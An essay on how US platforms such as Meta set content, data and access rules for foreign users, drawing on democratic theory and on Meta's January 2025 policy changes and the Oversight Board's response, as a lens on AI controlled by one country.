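# US technology platforms and their foreign users: what the record suggests about AI controlled by one country

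## How US platforms set rules for foreign users

A few US companies run the online services that much of the world uses to post, watch videos and talk. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, Google owns YouTube, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has owned X (formerly Twitter) since February 2026. Each service is a platform, meaning that it hosts what its users post and sets the rules for using it. WhatsApp fits this definition least well because it encrypts private messages and Meta cannot read them. The companies decide what a shopkeeper in Kenya may post, which country's privacy law covers her data, and whether she may have an account. She is a foreign user, someone who is neither a citizen nor a resident of the United States and cannot vote there. The United States is the companies' home state, the country whose law and politics bind them most directly.

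### How many users, and where they live

Meta (2026) reports that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of its apps in September 2026. It stopped publishing separate figures for Facebook and for each region after the end of 2023. But the United States has only about 340 million people, so even if all of them used a Meta app every day, nine in ten daily users would live elsewhere. The same calculation works for the other very large services, though duplicate accounts make it slightly less accurate.

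| Service | Latest company figure | Share outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | about 3.07 billion a month (December 2023) | at least 88% |
| Instagram | 3 billion a month (October 2025) | at least 88% |
| WhatsApp | more than 3 billion a month (2025) | at least 88% |
| YouTube | more than 2 billion signed-in users a month | at least 80% |
| X | at most 550 million a month (March 2026) | over 80% in 2022 |

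The Instagram figure comes from a Meta earnings call (2025). Social Media Today's *SpaceX filing provides insight into X, Grok and xAI* reported 550 million users for X alone, fewer than the 600 million X had claimed for two years. But the glossary in SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a filing for its sale of shares, defines a monthly user as anyone with an account who opened either X or Grok, the company's chatbot, in the past 30 days. X's own audience is therefore probably smaller than 550 million. The population floor does not help with a service of that size, so the share of users abroad in the table is based on Twitter's last quarterly report as a listed company, which counted 41.5 million of its 237.8 million daily users in the United States.

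### Content rules

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts to remove, restrict, label or promote. Meta publishes its rules for this as the Community Standards, which apply to Facebook and Instagram users in every country. In a recent change, announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta said it would remove content about QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, or Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, when the post also carries a signal of threat.

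Suppose a student in Jakarta shares a picture of an Antifa flag with an angry caption about burning down a ministry. Software scans the post and estimates how likely it is to break the written rule. If the estimate is high enough, the system removes the post without human review. If the estimate is lower, or if another user reports the post, it may go into a queue for human reviewers. Meta orders this queue by how severe the possible violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A reviewer then compares the post with the written standard. If the post is removed, the student gets a notice and can usually ask Meta to review the decision. If Meta upholds the removal, he may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review a small selection of such decisions. He therefore enters the process only at the end, to appeal a decision made under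 a rule that names two movements from US politics.

Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That could still amount to many mistakes, because people produced hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. The estimate is also a share of everything people posted, rather than of what Meta removed, so a user whose post was removed cannot learn from it how often removals are wrong.

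Leaving a post up can do far more damage than taking it down. *The Perils of Platform Misgovernance*, the introduction to a book on how platform companies govern, opens with Myanmar, where the military spread propaganda over Facebook during the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in 2016 and 2017. Facebook was so dominant there that a report it commissioned found as many Facebook users as internet users. The book assumes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would have paid a good part of his fortune to prevent what happened. It argues that the company lacked a way to learn what people far from its offices knew, and enough self-control to resist quick profits and threats from governments. If that is right, foreign users can fare badly even under a company that wishes them no harm.

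### Data rules

Data rules determine what a company may do with a user's information, and which country's regulator and courts can stop it. The clearest case dates from 2018. Until then, every Facebook member outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's international headquarters in Ireland. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to take effect on 25 May 2018, covers companies established in the EU even when they handle the data of people who live elsewhere. Under the Irish contracts, Facebook members in cities such as Lagos and São Paulo would therefore have had European privacy rights.

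Before a new EU privacy law took effect, Facebook changed its user contracts so that the law would cover fewer people. Ingram (2018), in *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach of new EU privacy law*, reported for Reuters that the law would have protected almost 1.9 billion Facebook users had it applied at once. The company kept Irish terms for Europeans only and moved the other 1.5 billion, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, onto terms with its head office in California. Benton Institute's *Facebook moves 1.5 billion users out of reach of new European privacy law* pointed to the fines Facebook could face. The law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, or roughly $1.6 billion on Facebook's 2017 revenue of about $40.7 billion.

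Facebook defended the change by saying it would offer the same privacy protections everywhere, whichever office a user had a contract with. Zuckerberg had promised to apply the regulation's "spirit" globally. The settings on a user's screen may have looked much the same in Nairobi and Paris, but a user in Paris could complain under the regulation to a European authority with the power to fine the company, while a user in Nairobi now had to rely on Facebook to keep its word. Facebook needed only new terms of service to make the change, and did so without asking the 1.5 billion users affected or needing a vote in any parliament.

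### Access rules

Access rules determine who may open and keep an account. The most familiar is the minimum age of 13 on Facebook and Instagram, which comes from an American law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. The law requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Most large platforms found it simpler to exclude younger children, and they applied the American age limit across most of the world.

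American officials are now tightening the same rule. In August 2026 Meta settled litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health with 52 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, for up to about $18.59 billion. KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates and Zuckerberg says Muse accounts have topped 10 million* (2026) reports that the company agreed to take steps to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and to put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts. The settlement may or may not better protect a child in Manila, but no foreign government was a party to it, so the child's parents had no official representing them. Age is also one of the milder grounds for exclusion, since US sanctions law, which a later section covers, can shut people out because of the country they live in.

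### Who makes the rules

Company choices, home-country law and informal pressure from home-country officials all shape these rules, and each calls for a different remedy. A company can reverse its own choice when its owner changes his mind or someone else buys it. *The Perils of Platform Misgovernance* describes Twitter as doing some of the most thoughtful work in the field until Musk bought it in 2022, and acting arbitrarily after that. At Meta, the choice rests largely with Zuckerberg. In October 2026 its board approved a new class of nonvoting shares, which lets the company raise money for AI while he keeps control, so even many of Meta's future shareholders will have no say in its rules.

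US statutes, regulations and court orders affect foreign users when a company writes their requirements into its general terms, which apply in every country. The minimum age of 13 is one example. Other governments also pass laws that bind platforms, but these usually affect only what people in that country can see. In the second half of 2025, Meta imposed more than 27 million restrictions on Facebook and Instagram content because of local law, down from more than 35 million in the previous half-year. The company attributed the fall mainly to fewer automatic blocks in Indonesia. These restrictions hide a post from people in one country and leave it visible everywhere else.

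Officials can also ask, threaten or reward a company without passing any law, and this informal pressure is harder to see. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives that senior Biden administration officials had pressed Meta for months in 2021 to take down some posts about COVID-19. He added that the decision to remove content had been the company's own. Both statements can be true, which makes it hard to prove that pressure caused a removal. Two US states and five individuals sued over the same kind of contact between officials and platforms. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing to sue, largely because they could not trace particular removals to the government when the platforms had their own reasons to act.

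It is similarly unclear whether President Trump influenced Meta's rule on Antifa. He designated Antifa a domestic terrorist organisation in September 2025, and Meta announced the rule six months later. The timing is suspicious but does not establish a link, and the rule treats QAnon, whose followers revere Trump, the same way.

### Why US law leaves the companies so free

US platforms are largely free to decide what users may post, partly because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users write. If a stranger libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the stranger but generally cannot sue Meta. The section also protects a company that removes material in good faith because it finds the material objectionable. A platform therefore runs little legal risk in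 the United States whether it leaves a post up or takes it down. The exceptions include federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, some sex-trafficking claims.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech but does not bind private companies, so a user whose lawful post is removed has no constitutional claim against the platform. It also protects the platform from the government. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld a Texas law that barred large platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they expressed, and *The Perils of Platform Misgovernance* warned that moderation of partisan misinformation might end if the ruling stood. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), and the majority reasoned that choosing and arranging other people's posts in a feed is a form of expression. Congress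 could repeal Section 230, but it could not as easily remove the protection that the First Amendment gives platforms.

The arrangement favours the company over its foreign users. The company has First Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad do not, and its reasoning also covers foreign individuals abroad. Winning in their own country's courts may not help foreign users much either. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, an American court may not enforce a foreign libel judgment against an online service unless the judgment is consistent with Section 230. A foreign court can still reach any staff, money or customers the company has in that court's country, so the size of a country's market matters a good deal.

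### What it would mean to hold a platform to account

The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), describe accountability as a relation in which some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Judging requires information, so accountability requires standards, information and sanctions. Later sections assess each way of holding platforms to account against these three elements.

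Foreign users can already read Meta's standards and its twice-yearly reports on how it enforces them, although Meta wrote the standards and chooses the figures. Americans are far better placed to penalize the company. KSAT reported that in October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion to New Mexico, a state of about two million people, after a jury found that the company had deceived users about privacy on Facebook. Most countries with many times that population have never imposed a penalty close to that size.

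Better procedure might not close the gap. In *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance*, Haggart and Iglesias Keller distinguish the quality of a rule-making process from its results and from the power of the people affected to change the rules. They argue that proposals without roots in a national democracy tend to offer good process in place of that power, and they doubt that any amount of participation would give users the power that citizens have. *The Perils of Platform Misgovernance* is more hopeful. It proposes that companies pay randomly selected groups of ordinary people, many of them from poorer countries, to hear appeals, propose rules and in some cases veto them. The disagreement depends partly on whether anyone outside the company could stop it from abolishing these groups once they became inconvenient. It also depends on what foreigners are owed, and whether being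 affected by a rule, or being bound by it, is enough to entitle them to a say in it.

The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence. American companies again serve users all over the world, and in June 2026 a US order barred foreign nationals from two AI models. AI hegemony means that one country controls the leading AI systems and others depend on them. What, if anything, are foreigners entitled to when companies in a country where they cannot vote set rules for them? Has any way of holding those companies to account secured it? Are the answers a good guide to how foreigners would fare under AI hegemony?

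## When being governed gives a right to a say

A shopkeeper in Kenya who sells through Facebook has to follow rules that neither she nor anyone she voted for helped to write. She would have an obvious complaint if a foreign government imposed rules on her in this way, but it is less obvious that she has one against a company whose service she chose to use. Whether she does depends partly on what platforms do to people, and partly on the older question of who has a right to take part in a decision.

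### Why a people cannot vote itself into being

Democracy means rule by the people, but somebody first has to decide who the people are. Theorists call this the democratic boundary problem. Deciding by vote requires a list of voters, and if people disagree about the list, they need an earlier vote, which requires its own list. The political theorist Frederick Whelan set out this regress in a 1983 article, which *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) calls pioneering. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, made a related point in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989): if a group has no rightful claim to decide something, a fair vote inside the group does not give it one.

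During the conflict in Northern Ireland, for example, voters there, across the island of Ireland and across the United Kingdom might each have chosen a different future for the territory. A fair vote would not have shown which of these electorates should decide.

Whelan concluded that democracy in practice needs separate peoples with boundaries between them. States can at least start from the borders they inherited, but a platform has only its list of account holders, which changes every day and leaves out people who are harmed by the service but don't have accounts. *Platform Democracy Now!* (Gowder 2023) describes the difficulty a company would have in consulting the Rohingya. Myanmar's government could hardly represent them, so the company would have to choose organisations that did, and it could choose fairly only if it already represented the Rohingya fairly itself.

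Gowder proposes starting with a reasonably inclusive body and letting it admit groups that later claim a place, with a bias towards saying yes, rather than trying to draw the boundary in advance. This breaks the regress, but the body still needs a way to tell a good claim from a bad one.

### Affected interests and binding rules

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin defended a very broad version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He pointed out that nobody can list the people a decision affects until they know what the decision is. Suppose Meta is considering whether to remove posts that call named people traitors. The people who wrote them lose something if the posts are removed, but the people named may be in danger if they stay up. The outcome may depend on which of these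 groups takes part. Goodin therefore proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for many decisions means nearly everyone in the world. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argued that even in an ideal world where anyone might have a vote, there would be limits on what people could vote about.

Other theorists have tried to make the principle less sweeping. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* ties inclusion to people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, examine whether a person's vote should count for more when a decision affects her more. Either approach would distinguish someone annoyed by a new Facebook layout from someone whose life is endangered by a post.

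The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone a rule binds or coerces. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, uses the coercion version to argue that a state may not close its borders without giving foreigners a part in the decision. He starts from personal autonomy, which he understands, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, as a person's control over her own life. Autonomy requires the mental capacity to form plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from other people's will. Coercion always damages a person's independence, even if it leaves her with plenty of options. Abizadeh infers that a democratic state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, by letting them take part in the decision as free equals. Since fences, guards and deportation coerce foreigners as well as citizens, he concludes that foreigners must have a part in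 deciding on them.

Abizadeh rejects the view that a state has to justify its coercion only to its own people, because that view assumes a boundary around the people that no democratic procedure could have justified. Drawing the boundary also exercises power over the people it leaves out.

In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), David Miller disputes a different step. He distinguishes coercion, which forces someone to do a particular thing, as when a robber demands a wallet, from prevention, which rules out one option but leaves others, as when a locked gate closes one path. Miller argues that prevention need not undermine autonomy, so border controls can restrict foreigners' freedom without entitling them to a vote. His argument is weaker when every other path is closed too, because the walker then lacks an adequate range of options.

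Suppose that Meta deletes one of the Kenyan shopkeeper's posts. Her neighbour has never had a Facebook account, but a stranger posts his name and address with a false accusation, the post goes viral, and a crowd attacks him. (The killings in Ethiopia behind a lawsuit in Kenya, which a later section covers, raise the same issue.)

| Test | The shopkeeper | Her neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Do Meta's decisions affect this person's interests? | Yes, perhaps slightly | Yes, gravely |
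| Do Meta's content rules bind this person? | Yes | No |
| Does Meta coerce this person? | Doubtful | No |

It is doubtful that Meta coerces even the shopkeeper. Abizadeh defines a coercive act as one that takes away an option the person would otherwise have had, but the shopkeeper could post on Meta's platform only because Meta let her. Meta also has no police, and deleting a post looks more like locking a gate than demanding someone's wallet. Her claim under the all-subjected principle therefore rests on Meta's rules being binding on her. The principle gives no claim to the neighbour, who has far more at stake, and that is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

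The choice of principle also matters for claims against the US government. The American law on children's data binds Meta, which then sets a minimum age that applies to a twelve-year-old in Manila. Both decisions affect her, but only Meta's rule binds her directly. Using the all-subjected principle against Congress therefore requires arguing that a state also subjects people to its power when it acts on them through a company.

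### Whether a platform governs or only sets terms

The argument that foreign users deserve a say has three premises: platforms govern the people who use them, anyone who governs people must justify that power to them, and users abroad have no way to demand that justification.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a definition of governing that can test the first premise. He describes power as one party's ability to shape another's prospects, options and attitudes when the other cannot do the same in return. He defines governing as deciding on, applying and enforcing the rules by which an institution works, and by that definition Meta governs Facebook.

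A defender of the platforms could say that Meta's rules are only the terms of a private contract, like a restaurant's dress code. A restaurant also makes and enforces rules, but few people think its customers deserve a vote on them.

Much of what platforms do does not fit that description well. *Platform Federalism* (Monteiro, 2026) lists powers well beyond removing posts, including ranking them, choosing default settings and designing how people can respond. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would give more weight to comments, reshares and emoji reactions. The company later stopped counting the "angry" reaction after its own research linked it to posts that broke the rules. These weights changed what some two billion people saw, but no user could have found them in a contract and agreed to them. Monteiro regards this control as political power in its own right because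 it shapes how people form opinions.

Lazar's standards become stricter as the stakes rise, so a dress code needs little justification. Gowder thinks few people suffer seriously when a platform takes down one of their posts, except those with a lot of money at stake. Lazar accepts that promoting or demoting one person's post may matter little, but he points out that such decisions can together decisively affect public debate. The first premise is therefore much stronger for a platform's rules and ranking systems than for any single removal. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, and Lazar includes ChatGPT's refusals of prompts among the decisions that may need explaining.

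### Consent and the cost of leaving

The second premise is that anyone who governs people must justify that power to them. Lazar says the justification must cover what the power is for, how its holder uses it, and who has the right to hold it. He thinks the right to govern people has to come from democratic authorisation, and that competence alone is not enough.

Meta might say that its users authorised it when they clicked "agree". Lazar compares authorisation with consent, which suggests that clicking "agree" carries little weight unless users know what they are agreeing to and can later withdraw their agreement. Few users study the terms before accepting them. When Facebook put its rules to a vote in 2009, a *Los Angeles Times* columnist estimated that working out the choice would take "an hour of eye-strain". The terms can also change after a user accepts them, as Facebook's did in 2018.

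The consent argument is stronger if people can easily leave. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a critique of Abizadeh, argues that a state must democratically justify its coercion only to people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. If that is true of states, a user who can close her account at any time has a weak claim to a say in a platform's rules.

Exit means leaving a service for another without losing more than the user can bear, so closing an account is not enough. The shopkeeper could close hers in a few minutes, but her customers would still be on Facebook. A rival with better rules is of little use to her until they move, and each of them has the same reason to wait for the others. If she moves her business to WhatsApp, she is still dealing with Meta. In Myanmar, where Facebook dominated the internet, users had hardly any alternatives. Abizadeh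 similarly argues that the variety of societies in the world gives people valuable options only if they can enter those societies.

Some users can leave much more easily. Someone who only watches short videos can choose among Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, so the consent argument against him is fairly strong. Leaving an AI service may be easier or harder than this, and a later section examines the question. But being able to leave doesn't help the neighbour, who never had an account and never agreed to anything.

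Lazar's own theory also leaves a gap here. Users consent individually, but authorisation comes from a political community acting collectively, and Facebook's users in Kenya and the United States do not obviously form one, so the boundary problem returns. Lazar can set it aside when he writes about what the powerful owe a democratic public, but anyone who extends his argument to foreign users has to address it.

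### A company that means well

Even if Meta's rules were excellent, it applied them carefully in Swahili, and the shopkeeper had never lost a post, Meta could still change the rules tomorrow, and she could do nothing about it. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it. The classic illustration is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave is still not free, because he depends on the master's continued goodwill.

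This helps to explain what was wrong with Facebook's change of contracts in 2018. Even if the company kept its word on privacy, users in Africa and Asia lost the legal power to make it do so. When Musk bought Twitter, its users learned that a company's goodwill guarantees little.

Lazar rejects Pettit's account. He thinks removing every possibility of interference is neither possible nor desirable, and would instead protect people against the risk of wrongful interference. He also thinks the idea of domination combines several concerns, such as individual liberty and social equality, that are clearer when kept apart. On his view, the shopkeeper's liberty depends on how likely Meta is to treat her wrongly. Pettit and Lazar would disagree most about a company with firm habits and a long record of restraint. The risk is large enough to worry them both when one man controls the company or can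 sell it to another.

To be protected from domination by Meta, the shopkeeper needs a check that the company cannot remove when it becomes inconvenient. A court, a regulator or a rival service might provide one. Protection from domination does not by itself require a vote, and one vote among three billion would give her almost no control over the company.

### Whether users abroad already have a channel

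The third premise, that users abroad have no channel, is only partly true. The First Amendment keeps even Americans from changing most of Meta's content rules through Congress, so their advantage is mainly that their courts and officials can punish the company. Users abroad also have governments, and some of those governments have markets large enough to put real pressure on Meta.

The premise applies more to people whose governments are weak, and most to those whose governments are hostile to them. The Rohingya could not ask Myanmar's rulers to take up their complaint about military propaganda. Fung and Gray's *All-Affected Principle* describes the general problem that a decision can profoundly affect people's interests even when a territory-based democracy gives them no way to influence it.

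A company could open its own channel for users to have a say. To assess such a channel, Haggart and Iglesias Keller use a scheme that the political scientist Vivien Schmidt developed for the European Union. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people a platform affects can shape its rules and change the platform itself. Throughput legitimacy depends on how the platform makes and applies its rules, including whether the process is open and works. Output legitimacy depends on the results and whether they fit the values of the people they affect. A body without elected members, such as a central bank, can still have input legitimacy because elected politicians created it and can alter it, but Facebook's users have no comparable power over Facebook.

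Facebook once held votes on its rules. Gowder recounts that fewer than 1% of users took part in 2009, when the company required 30% turnout for a result to be binding. Some users found the notices in their spam folders. In 2012 Facebook held a final vote on whether to end this voting. A huge majority of voters wanted to keep it, but turnout again fell short and the company ended it. Gowder doubts that higher turnout would have helped much, since a yes-or-no majority vote is a poor way to settle complex rules for hundreds of millions of people with different cultures and interests.

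The votes gave users some input, but the process was so poor that the input was worthless. This fits Haggart and Iglesias Keller's view that a bad process can discredit both participation and results. They also think that even a very good process adds little legitimacy if users have no power over the rules and the results serve them badly. A company that publishes its reasons and hears appeals may improve many decisions without answering the shopkeeper's complaint about who makes the rules.

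### What foreign users can claim

A right to "a say" is too vague to establish what a company must do. Foreign users might claim protection of their rights, freedom to leave, a hearing or a vote, and some of these claims are much easier to justify than others.

Protection of rights has the fewest requirements. The neighbour has a claim that Meta should not recklessly help a crowd to find him, whether or not he has an account and whichever electorate he belongs to. Abizadeh distinguishes liberal from democratic justification. Liberal justification requires rules that anyone could accept as a free and equal person, and an enlightened autocrat could in principle write them. Good rules that Meta made alone could therefore satisfy the neighbour's claim, provided that they were enforceable enough to protect him when the company's interests changed.

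The consent argument implies that users should be free to leave. If Meta justifies its rules by its users' agreement, it cannot reasonably make withdrawing that agreement ruinous. Monteiro's plan includes collective data portability, so that a community could move its data to another service together. That would ease the problem of the shopkeeper whose customers are all waiting for one another to leave. It would also reduce domination, though only for people who have another service to go to.

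A hearing means that the company tells a user which rule she broke, gives its evidence and reasons, and considers her reply. Lazar's standards for how the powerful should act support a user's claim to a hearing. This claim largely avoids the boundary problem because it is clear from the decision who may contest it. The neighbour could also claim a hearing if Facebook ignored his request to take down the post with his address. A full hearing would be excessive for each of the millions of removals that matter little. Lazar allows that a company may sometimes meet its duty by explaining a whole decision system, so that a reasonably competent citizen could tell whether it works properly.

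A claim to a vote, meaning an equal share in making the rules, is the hardest to establish. It depends on Abizadeh's democratic kind of justification, which requires people to actually take part, and it cannot avoid the boundary problem. The all-subjected principle would give a vote to account holders. The all-affected principle would add the neighbour and, on Goodin's reading, perhaps most of humanity.

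Gowder would replace the mass vote with paid, randomly selected groups like those described earlier, and open them to people who do not use the platforms. A local council might have up to fifty members, about four-fifths of them from the country or group it represents and the rest from the wider population. The company would have to explain publicly its response to any local rule change the council proposed. Local councils would choose the members of regional councils, which could block a rule change if a large majority of them, perhaps 80%, objected. A global council would consider groups' requests for their own local councils.

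Gowder's councils should be affordable. They would involve only a few thousand people, and he cites press reports that Facebook spent $13 billion in five years on some 40,000 moderation staff. But most users would never serve on a council, so the shopkeeper would get a chance of selection rather than a vote. The councils could also block some of the company's changes but not impose their own.

Monteiro criticises existing approaches to regulation for addressing how platforms govern but ignoring who governs. Monteiro's proposal would give more power to users but not to the neighbour. Communities of users would have primary authority over content rules and ranking, and users would bargain collectively with the company over the powers it kept. To persuade companies to accept this, American law could make their protection from lawsuits over users' posts conditional on it. The Kenyan shopkeeper's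 say in Facebook's rules would then depend on Congress, which she cannot vote for.

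## How US politics changed platform rules in 2025

On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would loosen its content rules. Almost none of Meta's users abroad could vote in the election Trump had just won, but two of the three main changes applied to them too.

### What Meta changed, and where

Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States but kept it elsewhere. Under the programme, it paid outside organisations to check suspicious posts, then labelled the false ones and showed them to fewer people. In the US, Meta replaced this with Community Notes, a system copied from X in which volunteers write short notes adding context to posts. Singman (2025), reporting for Fox News, quoted Zuckerberg as saying that the replacement would start in the US. According to Boursorama's *Que sont les "notes de la communauté"*,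 an explainer from the news agency AFP, the fact-checking programme includes more than 80 media organisations, one of which is AFP.

The second change, a rewritten policy on hateful conduct, applied worldwide. PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) quotes the policy as allowing "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Meta justified this exception by citing political and religious debate about homosexuality and transgender people. Users in Kenya, where gay sex can be punished with 14 years in prison, could now call gay people mentally ill on Facebook without breaking its rules.

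Meta also cut back automated detection worldwide. Its software had scanned posts for every kind of violation, but Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that it would now focus on serious ones, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them, and would require a higher level of confidence before its software removed anything. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, an overview of its first rulings after the announcement, warns that this could have uneven consequences, especially in countries in crisis. A post with a lesser violation may now stay up in a group whose members all agree with it, because perhaps none of them will report it.

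### Whether politics caused the change

There is evidence for a political motive besides the date. In a 2024 book, Trump threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison if he did anything illegal in that year's election. When a reporter asked whether Meta's announcement was a response to such threats, Trump answered, "Probably." Kaplan, who had just taken over global affairs, explained the changes on *Fox & Friends*, a programme with a conservative audience. Daring Fireball (2025), a technology blog, describes him as a career Republican who served in George W. Bush's administration for all eight years.

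In his video for *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) complained that governments and older media had "pushed to censor more and more". He also took the recent elections as a sign that people wanted free speech to come first again. Meta had reason to fear the new administration, but it also had something to gain from it. Zuckerberg promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that regulate American companies. Inserra (2025) listed this promise among the announcement's praiseworthy parts in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*.

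Meta said it made the changes because it had been removing too much content. Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. EFF (2025), an American digital-rights group, agreed that automated systems had caused many errors and cited a report that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. The ideas predated the changes. Zuckerberg referred to a speech on free expression he had given at Georgetown University five years earlier, and FIRE, a free-speech organisation, said the changes closely followed recommendations it had published in 2024.

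Over-removal explains the change in detection fairly well. If software removes posts only at a higher confidence level, it will make fewer wrongful removals of every kind, whichever party they favour. Daring Fireball objected, however, that Meta gave no examples of posts it had been wrong to remove. Over-removal is a much weaker explanation for the hateful conduct policy. There Meta changed what the rule allowed, and Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) names immigration and gender identity as the main topics affected, both prominent in the US campaign.

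Meta's procedure also looks unusual for a planned correction. The Board said Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and had not published any prior study of their effect on human rights. Meta later replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand.

Nobody can know what Meta would have done if Trump had lost. The election may have pushed Zuckerberg into changes he would not otherwise have made, or given him an opening for changes he had wanted for years. The second possibility reflects better on Meta, but either way, the result of an American election probably determined when the rules changed for a user in Nairobi, and quite possibly what the new rules said about gay people and immigrants.

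### What happened to users abroad

Meta's clearest figure on wrongful removals after the change covers only the United States. In May 2025 Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes there had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It estimated that bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly worldwide over the same period, from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%.

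Neither figure is much use for judging the new hateful conduct policy. Meta counts a post as a violation only if it breaks the current rules, so insults that became acceptable in January 2025 are no longer counted, even if many more people now see them. There is little evidence from outside the company. SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, received 106 cases of content targeting women at its helpdesk in the first half of 2026, and it reports that platforms have become slower to respond. Because these are only the cases people brought to one helpdesk, they cannot establish how much abuse the January 2025 changes caused.

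Defenders of the changes can argue that looser rules also help dissidents abroad, whose posts platforms sometimes wrongly remove. BSR, a consultancy that Meta hired, found in 2022 that the company had removed too much Arabic content during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. The Electronic Frontier Foundation hoped that Meta would apply its lighter restrictions uniformly, not only to topics that divide Americans.

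However, Meta kept scanning for terrorism, and its rules on terrorist and other dangerous organisations are a common source of mistaken removals in Arabic. A journalist in Gaza who quotes a Hamas statement probably gained little from the change. People whose posts are wrongly flagged by software for lesser offences may have gained more. In one of the Board's cases, Meta had removed a drag artist's video over a slur the artist had used to describe themselves, which its rules allow. The change therefore plausibly helped some users, but Meta has not published figures showing how many dissidents it helped.

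### An older imbalance

Meta was giving foreign users less attention than US users well before 2025. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave thousands of internal documents to the US authorities and the press. Citing these documents, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that staff and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding and dealing with false or misleading posts, and that only 13% of those hours went to content from outside the United States. *The New York Times* described a document showing that 87% of the budget for classifying misinformation went to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world, when North Americans made up about 10% of daily users.

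Facebook answered that the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked abroad. That objection was reasonable in 2021, and it means that fact-checking offset some of the imbalance. Meta now hopes to phase out the fact-checking programme. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites media reports that Meta renewed its fact-checking contracts for 2026 with less money.

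Newer figures on how Meta divides its moderation spending between countries are hard to find. The Board once asked Meta for numbers on account restrictions, broken down by region and country. Meta marked that request complete in its report on the second half of 2025, pointing to reports it publishes under European law. Those reports cover only EU member states, so users in Kenya or the Philippines cannot use them to find out how their own countries fare.

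### What the Oversight Board obtained

On 23 April 2025, the Board published its first rulings since the announcement, covering 11 cases. Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but the 17 recommendations it made do not. The January changes did not alter the outcome of any case. The Board allowed two posts criticising transgender people's access to bathrooms and sports, and ordered Meta to remove three that had encouraged violence against Muslims and immigrants during the 2024 riots in Britain.

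The Oversight Board also ordered Meta to remove two posts about immigration, one in Poland and one in Germany (*Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants*, 2025). The Polish post used a racist term for black people, and the German one said that the country needed no more "gang-rape specialists". Meta had left both up. In a statement carried by InnovationAus, the company welcomed the rulings that left up or restored posts but did not address those that required removals.

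The recommendations had more potential to help foreign users, because they concerned the rules themselves. Meta answered most of them cautiously in June 2025.

| What the Board recommended | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Examine how the January changes affect LGBTQ people and immigrants, reduce the risks and report every six months | Assessing feasibility |
| Remove the term "transgenderism" from the hateful conduct policy | Assessing feasibility |
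| Add the Polish term to the list of banned slurs | Assessing feasibility |
| Consult affected groups when auditing lists of slurs | Implementing in full |
| Stop presuming that an attack on a group refers to a minority of its members | Refused |
| Compare Community Notes with fact-checking, especially when public safety is at risk | Assessing feasibility |

On the first of these, Meta promises only to consider whether the study is feasible, in a reply it later added to its page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024). The refusal may matter more for everyday moderation. Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024) explains that the company allows even its most serious category of attack if the post refers to "some" or "lots of" a group, because the target might be less than half of the group. The Board wanted Meta to remove such attacks unless the post clearly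 referred to a smaller subset.

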